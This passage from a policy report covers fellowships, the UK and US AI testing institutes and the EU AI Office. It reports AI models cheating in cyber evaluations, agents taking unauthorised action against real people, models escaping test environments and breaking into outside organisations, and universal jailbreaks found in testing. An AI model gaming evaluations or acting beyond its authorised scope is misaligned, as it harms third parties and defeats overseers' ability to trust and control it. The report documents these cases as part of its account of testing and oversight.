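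Agencies have no such duty when they make a general request for views. The White House received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. Officials cannot have read them all carefully, and a letter that repeated a familiar position probably had no effect. Comments are most useful when they contain something the agency lacks, such as test results, a cost estimate or corrected wording.

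Congressional committees choose their own witnesses, so researchers usually testify only after staff get to know them. The Pennsylvania State University group found that answering a request from a congressional office takes only a few hours.

Advisory panels meet more often and give their members some standing. US law requires their membership to be fairly balanced but gives the official who appoints the members much discretion. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an AI safety board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In January 2025, under the new administration, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees.

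Specialists with enough time can do policy work alongside their research. Horizon runs a virtual Career Accelerator from September to May, and La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists graduate students and professors among those the program suits. Military reserves are another part-time route. In 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as reserve lieutenant colonels, and they kept their jobs.

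### Whether outside money buys influence

The main objection to fellowships and secondments is that people who pay for a specialist may get something in return. This objection became prominent in October 2023, when Politico reported on Horizon's fellows in Congress and the agencies. Their money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki lists $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

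Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, to speculative long-term dangers. They also pointed to ties between Open Philanthropy and the leading AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and some licensing ideas popular in the same circles might have protected established companies from new competitors. Supporters of faster AI development have since complained about the wider network of groups that Open Philanthropy funds.

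The criticism is partly about funders' profits and partly about their beliefs. The worry about profit seems weak in Horizon's case, since strict rules on frontier models would have cost both Anthropic and its competitors money, and a few fellowships would be an odd way to protect an investment. The worry about beliefs is more plausible. A funder who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone can influence policy without instructing fellows, by supporting an organisation that attracts people who already share the concern and places them where few colleagues know enough to argue.

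Horizon replies that it discloses its funders, gives them no say in choosing or placing fellows, and promotes no policy agenda. It also says that the host organisation fully supervises and directs a fellow's work. Its defenders add that Congress and the agencies have little money of their own for such posts, and that without fellows, offices would depend even more on company lobbyists.

Disclosing who pays a fellow helps the office that accepts the fellow, but it does less for later readers of the fellow's drafts, who may not know who the funder was. The host office's control over its fellows guards against one who openly pushes a cause. It is weaker against one who leaves an option off a list in good faith, because offices usually take fellows to work on subjects that their own staff cannot check. However, Akerlof and colleagues found that congressional offices mostly use science to support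 positions they already hold, which limits how far any fellow can change those positions.

The reported cases and published criticism concern who funds the fellowships and what fellows tend to believe. None describes a known instance of Open Philanthropy dictating a fellow's work. Horizon also runs a fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in science, so officials with little sympathy for Horizon's early funders evidently still find its fellows useful.

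The best evidence that donations can distort policy comes from research on corporate giving. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. They found that a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after the company's foundation gave it money. Grantees' comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When grantees commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments. Companies may have been funding groups that already agreed with them, but even then, a regulator who treated their comments as independent would have been misled.

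AAAS drew this kind of criticism in December 2023, when Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a special group of AI fellows in the Senate through AAAS. AAAS answered that the companies had no part in selecting the fellows or directing their work. The donors had a direct commercial interest in the laws that the host offices were writing. The money went through a large scientific society, but several non-profits in Bertrand and colleagues' study were also intermediaries.

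Conflicts of interest are most acute for secondees from AI companies, because they expect to return to their employers. Small Wars Journal reports that Anthropic engineers with clearances work inside the National Security Agency, where they help to test and secure commercial models. Under an executive order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Few people are better placed than the engineers to explain to the agency how the models fail, and there is no public evidence that they take part in the director's decisions. But a competitor whose model the NSA classified differently from Anthropic's would have reason to ask whether they did.

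A study of US patent examiners by Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) suggests that the prospect of a future job can influence officials even without a formal tie to the employer. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. An official who hopes to join an AI company likewise has some reason to avoid offending it. The Tech Force could create similar incentives, because it brings in managers from technology companies and offers its younger staff contact with future employers.

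The IPA covers non-profits but not companies. LawAI suggests including companies, with safeguards against undue influence, and Salvador and colleagues want to extend a Pentagon exchange with private companies to AI posts across the government. Both proposals would bring in knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Borrowing company staff seems reasonable for containing an incident or repairing a system, where success is fairly easy to see. It is much riskier for writing the rules a company must obey, and an agency could keep secondees out of that work without losing most of their value.

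Random assignment could help settle the dispute over Horizon. If more suitable offices ask for fellows than Horizon can supply, it could choose among them by lot and let independent researchers compare the bills, hearings and letters of offices with and without fellows a year later. The comparison would show whether fellows shifted attention towards their funder's priorities, at least if the effect was large, or mainly helped offices do competently what they already intended to do.

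Horizon's reply that other money is lacking is the easiest of its replies to make obsolete. Funding all 150 people it has reportedly placed at once, at $153,000 each, would cost about $23 million a year. That is less than half of what Salvador and colleagues want Congress to spend on subsidising the Tech Force.

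## Government institutes that test AI models: Britain and the United States

Fellows and secondees often work alone, among colleagues who cannot check their claims. In 2023 Britain and the United States also each set up an institute that brings AI specialists together in one office and gives them frontier models to test. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. By late 2026 the British prime minister was quoting his institute's warnings in Parliament, while the American institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

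### From an access agreement to a decision

In both countries, companies voluntarily give the institutes unreleased models to test, under agreements with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as related research. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then director of UK AISI, wrote that the British government's broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute.

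The kind of access testers have limits what they can find. If they get only the finished product, they can try to get past its safeguards, but they cannot easily tell how dangerous the model would be without them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic used to give government researchers much more: models at several stages of development, configurations that customers never saw, and internal security information.

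After the tests, the institute tells the company what it found, ideally while there is still time to fix it. In joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, UK AISI found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. The institute also briefs officials in private and may publish some of the results. Publication informs people officials would not think to brief, such as a hospital's IT manager, and lets outside researchers look for mistakes. The findings lead to change only if a minister, a regulator or a company acts on them.

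UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (Fortune, 2026). One model can undergo several evaluations, so these figures do not show which institute did more.

### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had given early access to UK AISI and to technology companies including Google, Nvidia and Apple, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

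AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran. One was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. Each exercise tests only one skill, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines.

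For that reason UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

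Because ten attempts are so few, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This imprecision matters less because attackers can try more than once. Even at 7%, they would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, though on a real network the failures might alert somebody.

UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended network, because the institute's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second range, which focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial ones. The institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when performance was still improving, so the scores probably understate what a well-funded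 attacker could achieve.

What UK AISI told Anthropic and ministers in private about this model is not public. The published evaluation gives scores, limits and advice, but omits details that would help an attacker. The advice was fairly routine (install security updates, control access, keep logs), which is appropriate if the main danger is to weakly defended networks.

Officials acted within days. By 12 April the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority were holding urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and major banks, according to Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026). On 15 April two ministers warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required a small number of highly skilled criminals.

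It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. Regulators could have reacted to Anthropic's own announcement, and the US Treasury Secretary had already summoned the heads of large American banks. Ministers might have sent much the same letter without the institute. UK AISI probably contributed a clearer idea of who was most at risk, and an independent check on a company that had commercial reasons to make its model sound formidable.

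The institute's knowledge also did not get British banks access to Mythos, which they hoped to use to search their own systems for weaknesses. Six weeks after the first alarm, they still did not have it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis and that the delay seemed to come from the process with the US administration, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

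The evaluation was soon out of date. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished one of the multi-step simulations, and later that month a newer version of Mythos completed all of them, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. UK AISI, which has some of the best access to models in the world, underestimated the pace of progress twice in half a year. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold per year. In February it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year, and the new models then exceeded that trend too.

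Keeping up will be expensive. In July the institute warned that tests on a small computing budget can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to read what the models did as well as count their successes.

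### A letter to the prime minister

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted UK AISI to a parliamentary committee. The institute's two directors had sent him a private briefing, which he asked them to publish that afternoon (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that, on the current course, AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

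Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting.

Few specialist offices get this close to a head of government. The directors had called themselves "highly uncertain", and Burnham repeated those words to the committee, although officials often ignore how precise an estimate is. He also had other reasons to act. A cyberattack, probably with help from AI tools, had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already opening, and the institute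 had material ready for it.

The prime minister also chose which advice the public would see. This letter supported his plans. If the directors had called them inadequate, he could have left it unpublished.

### How UK AISI hired quickly

The British government gave the institute an initial £100 million and freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, compares it to "great startups within government". Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains that the institute can pay more than typical civil service posts and can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. These freedoms address three of the obstacles American agencies struggle with: procedure, pay and citizenship.

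AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 by May. In August 2025 it reported around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff.

Other advantages besides higher salaries probably helped UK AISI recruit researchers. They could test models that almost nobody outside the companies had seen, and they had priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. They could also concentrate on research because UK AISI, unlike the EU AI Office, did not have to enforce a law. A government that copied only the higher salaries might therefore recruit fewer researchers.

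Several of its leaders came from companies it tests. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left Google DeepMind to join, and Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute direct access to Downing Street but made that access depend on one person. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors' letter reached Burnham two months later, so the institute seems to have kept its access after she left those posts.

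| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $89 million), before new money | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025 | Just over 20 in late 2025 |
| Leaders in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | NIST's director, as acting head |
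| Law that establishes it | None | None |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ mostly in whether they count a loan to CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. It also says UK AISI has "more than three times" CAISI's staff. The table suggests a much larger staffing gap, so CAISI may have grown, or Transformer may have compared only technical staff.

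The funding gap is about to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread evenly over three years, this would raise the annual budget to £106 million.

### What survived in the American institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the center's new mission, which was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American models with those of adversaries, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"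 of American technology by foreign governments. By October 2026 the center had a third name, which included the words "Super Intelligence".

The first change of name is, by itself, only weak evidence of a political defeat for the people who had built the institute. Britain had dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, on the day it announced a deal with Anthropic to improve public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*), but UK AISI continued to study loss of control over AI.

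Much of CAISI's technical work continued too. It kept testing frontier models, signed up three more companies and published evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. In July 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington.

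Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. But the Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the entry formalities.

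Both accounts agree that the government picked Burns and then dropped him, but they differ on whether he had actually started and who made the decision. The department gave no reason for the reversal. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so a political motive seems more likely than concern about a conflict of interest. That concern was legitimate, since Burns would have been judging his former employer and its competitors, but Britain accepts the same conflict in several of UK AISI's leaders.

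Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*), although the department's April announcement had called him the next director. Representative Ro Khanna, in a letter published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both men. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

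The government also made the institute's work less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements and gave no explanation. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order.

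The halt was not quite complete, as CAISSI and UK AISI published a joint assessment in July of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Khanna complained that CAISSI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI plan, CAISSI was supposed to study these and publish its findings where appropriate. In November ABC News still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

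CAISSI had little influence on the most important decision of the year, even though it had a director at the time. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, his former AI adviser and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic, the point of contact was the Treasury Secretary, who does not oversee AI testing.

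Most of the expertise survived, though it lost its influence. The specialists could still find out what a model could do, but the people making the decision had no duty to ask them.

### Closer to the White House

In October a White House official defended the plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to two presidential advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. According to Reuters, the official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. Two former officials told ABC News that by November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

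The June export controls support the administration's argument, because CAISI's place inside NIST, a technical agency some distance from the president, did not help it when the White House was deciding on them. UK AISI also owes a lot of its influence to its closeness to the prime minister, and nobody thinks Leung's double role made the institute worthless. If the three officials are now present when the president's advisers discuss a model, they may prevent a mistake that a good report from NIST would not have.

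Greater White House involvement has so far coincided with less independence for the centre. The Information reported that around April Lutnick invited the two advisers to co-manage it. Burns's removal, Fall's departure and the halt in publication all happened at about that time or later, though this does not prove that the advisers caused any of it. The promised benefits were less evident, and CAISI's allocation was still $10 million in early November.

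Under an informal reporting line, NIST's director remains formally in charge, so if a finding by the testers never reaches the president, Congress may struggle to establish who removed it. Moving three people also significantly reduces the staff of an office that recently had just over 20.

There is more evidence for the fear of lost independence, though the new arrangement is only weeks old. An institute can have both access to its country's leader and freedom to publish. UK AISI has had both, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. If CAISSI published a similarly unwelcome report on an American company's model, that would be good evidence that its move towards the White House had not silenced it.

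### Legal footing

Many of CAISSI's supporters want Congress to write it into law. At present the administration can change its tasks, and no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee advanced in June 2026, would write the centre into law and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Department of Energy, State or Defense, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with testing for danger.

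The bill would do less for the centre's budget. A House rule stops such bills from exceeding a funding ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. That is less than a quarter of what UK AISI gets. An earlier draft of a broader AI bill would have authorised $100 million, but it stalled over a separate provision to override state laws.

Britain's experience suggests that a law is not essential. UK AISI has none, yet it kept its money and staff through a change of governing party in 2024 and a new prime minister in 2026. It has had political support throughout, so nobody knows how it would fare under a hostile government. A law would not guarantee much. CISA has one and still lost a third of its workforce, and the White House pandemic office was nearly empty even while the law required it to exist. A statute would probably protect CAISSI from abolition and help it recruit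 people who want a secure job, but it could not ensure that a president's advisers read its evaluations.

### Secrecy

The executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. CAISI's mission covers unclassified evaluations, so the order moved an important part of the work to other agencies. The NSA has advantages, since it knows a great deal about attacking computers and can compare a model's methods with secret ones. CISA is a weaker choice because the administration has cut its staff and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, as the Brennan Center points out.

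Some secrecy is necessary. A report that explains how a model broke into a power company's network would help criminals, and companies may share less information if they expect it to become public. But when every result is secret, outside researchers cannot correct mistakes, and businesses do not learn which defences to improve. Politicians of both parties have objected to this secrecy. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's involvement and asked the White House to let CAISSI publish as much of its research as possible.

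The Mythos Preview evaluation is a reasonable compromise between openness and secrecy. UK AISI published how often the model succeeded and what the tests left out, but withheld the attack methods. AISI also published a report on an incident in 2026, when AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later described changes to its security. Under a fully classified system, other testers might have had to discover the same problem themselves.

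### Dependence on consent

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model that the institute could not test before release, although similar American organisations did get access. UK AISI could still have tested the model later, but by then it would have been too late to change the safeguards that the first users relied on.

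When access is voluntary, companies could punish an institute for embarrassing them, and the institute could soften its reports to avoid this. The Mythos 5.1 case is not clear evidence of that, because only selected American organisations could use the model at all, and the US government had restricted foreign access to two other Anthropic models in June. UK AISI may now need that government's consent as well as the company's. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects access to get worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes his view that any British strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

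OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The credits give ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel with the two companies.

A law could require companies to submit models for testing, as the EU's regulator can in some circumstances. In Britain, such a law would work best for models that companies want to sell there. It would have given the government little power to demand access to Mythos 5.1, which no British customer could buy. The United States could compel its own companies much more easily, but its institute is smaller and weaker than Britain's.

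Testers can partly avoid the problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two institutes did not need permission to run Kimi K3. In 2026 UK AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost all private access could therefore still learn roughly what closed models had been able to do about half a year before. By then, at the rate of progress UK AISI estimated in February, the newest closed models would be able to complete tasks about 2.4 times as long.

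## The EU AI Office: a regulator that needs its own experts

UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release because Anthropic did not offer it. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, depends less on developers volunteering their models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information about models on the EU market, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The office's technical staff study many of the same questions as UK AISI's, but companies can challenge their findings in court.

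### From a first request to a decision

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions. If the answers are insufficient or there are signs of a systemic risk (the act's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control), it can evaluate the model. It can then order the developer to fix the problem or, in serious cases, withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

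A company that faces such a fine will pay good lawyers and engineers to look for mistakes in the evaluation. The Commission's procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, give the company chances to point them out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules cover access to models, the choice of outside experts, and the developer's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. An evaluation that ends in a fine would need roughly the following work.

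| Step | What staff have to do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Find out which tests the developer ran, and notice which are missing | Machine learning, legal drafting |
| Justify an evaluation | Show that the answers were insufficient or that the model may pose a systemic risk | Risk assessment, administrative law |
| Get access | Decide whether they need the finished product, the source code or the weights, and keep these secure | Software engineering, information security |
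| Appoint experts | Find people who know the danger and have no ties to the developer | Knowledge of the field, ethics rules |
| Test the model | Build tasks, draw out the model's full ability and check for cheating | Model evaluation, plus biology or cyber defence |
| Preserve the evidence | Record versions, settings and every attempt, so that others can repeat the test | Statistics, digital forensics |
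| Hear the developer | Share the findings, protect trade secrets and answer objections | Litigation, with help from the testers |
| Decide | Choose a measure or fine that fits the breach | Law, economics |

Hardly anyone has all these skills, and lawyers and engineers need to work together rather than one after the other. A lawyer who asks for "all safety tests" may get thousands of pages without the one result that matters. An engineer would know to ask how the success rate changed with the number of attempts, but might forget to state the legal basis of the request.

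A regulator also needs stronger evidence than an adviser does. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, three successes in ten attempts were enough to warn ministers. Suppose the Commission had to prove that a model completed an attack in more than 20% of its attempts, although the act sets no such threshold. Three successes in ten would not be enough, because the true rate could be as low as 7%. Thirty in a hundred would barely be enough, because the plausible range narrows to 21–40%. At UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, a hundred attempts could use 10 billion tokens, and someone would have to check the logs.

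Legal powers make companies more guarded. A developer that shares an embarrassing result with a testing institute risks a bad report, but a regulator may fine it. This may be one reason the office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects to continue alongside the formal powers. These talks also need specialists, because an official who cannot follow a developer's explanation will not know when to stop talking and send a formal demand.

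When a company is reluctant to share information, the office can interview its employees during an investigation. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

### How many people the office has

Much of the AI Office does work other than enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, whose work also covers robotics, health care and the adoption of AI. In September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, Transformer reported. It evidently missed that target, since in June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to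 Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Counts of the safety unit differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined total of 71 for the safety and compliance units, and said the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two in 2027. McNeil's report that the office was adding 38 people probably refers to the same posts.

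Outside estimates of the need are much higher. The think tank Pour Demain compared the office's projected staff and budget with the demands of enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200. Both are forecasts of a workload that did not yet exist, since the office sent its first formal request only in August 2026. Voss was also arguing against a Commission proposal he thought far too low, so there is reason to treat his figure as a political demand.

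Still, a rough calculation suggests that neither estimate is excessive. In August the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright alone. The two units have 71 people, a little over two per company. If a full evaluation took ten people six months, which is only a guess, four evaluations a year would occupy half of the safety unit. The posts expected in 2027 would bring the two units to about 111 people, 49 short of Pour Demain's estimate and 89 short of Voss's.

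The office's work is also growing. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, expanded the office's enforcement powers and clarified its supervisory role, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office now also supervises AI products that a company builds on its own model, and those that are part of very large online platforms.

### Hiring under EU rules

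In 2025 the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But AI companies pay far more, and managers have little room to raise their offers because the Commission's pay scales are rigid.

Staff must also normally be EU citizens, which excludes most people who work on frontier models in California and many in London. According to András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, there is probably no formal quota for each of the 27 nationalities, but there is political pressure for a balance. If the best three candidates for three model evaluation jobs are all German, that pressure can delay an appointment or change who gets it.

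Hiring is slow. The Commission fills most permanent posts through competitions open to the whole Union, and even the AI Office's recruitment took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, said some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The jobs are also in Brussels, while many European AI researchers prefer London, Paris or the United States. In 2025, at least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI, which hired faster, partly because it could ignore most of these rules.

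Good people have joined despite these obstacles. The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and UK AISI. The posts expected in 2027 are contract positions, which the Commission can usually fill through a simpler procedure than a full competition. The citizenship rule may be the easiest obstacle to reduce, because EU staff regulations allow exceptions in principle. Changing the pay scales would require new legislation, and a special scale for AI experts would be hard to justify to the Commission's other specialists, such as nuclear engineers and epidemiologists.

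Two of the office's most important technical posts stayed empty for a long time. In September 2025 it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser, about nineteen months after applications closed and days before the office could order an evaluation. He has a role in testing and evaluating models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It is less clear whether the safety unit has a permanent head.

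### The scientific panel

The AI Act gives the office another source of expertise, a panel of independent scientists who keep their existing jobs. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. Eleven of the members listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* come from elsewhere, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The panel also includes Markus Anderljung, a Swede whose 2023 paper suggested the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

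Members advise the office, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations. They can also send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Suppose a member discovers that a model on sale gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. She records the facts, her reasons for concern and the developer's contact details. If at least 31 of the 60 members agree, the alert goes to the office, which has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. The two weeks start only when the office considers the alert complete, and it can ask for more information.

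An alert can lead to a demand for documents, an evaluation or an order to the developer. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties to assess dangers and report incidents, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel can make the office consider a danger that its staff have missed or that their superiors would rather ignore, but it cannot make the office act.

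The panel has less independence in gathering evidence. To get a company's documents, a member must be working on an assigned task and have the support of a third of the panel, and the office can still refuse. The rules provide pay for tasks that the office requests, so members seem to go unpaid when they prepare an alert on their own initiative. Most members also have other jobs. Because the panel decides by majority vote, 31 people, few of whom are likely to be virologists, would have to judge the warning about the virus.

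The Commission also appointed the panel late. Developers had duties under the act from August 2025, but the Commission could not fully enforce them for the first twelve months. It planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that period, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), but it appointed the members only after ten of those months had passed.

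### OpenAI and Anthropic

The office faced its first serious test before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

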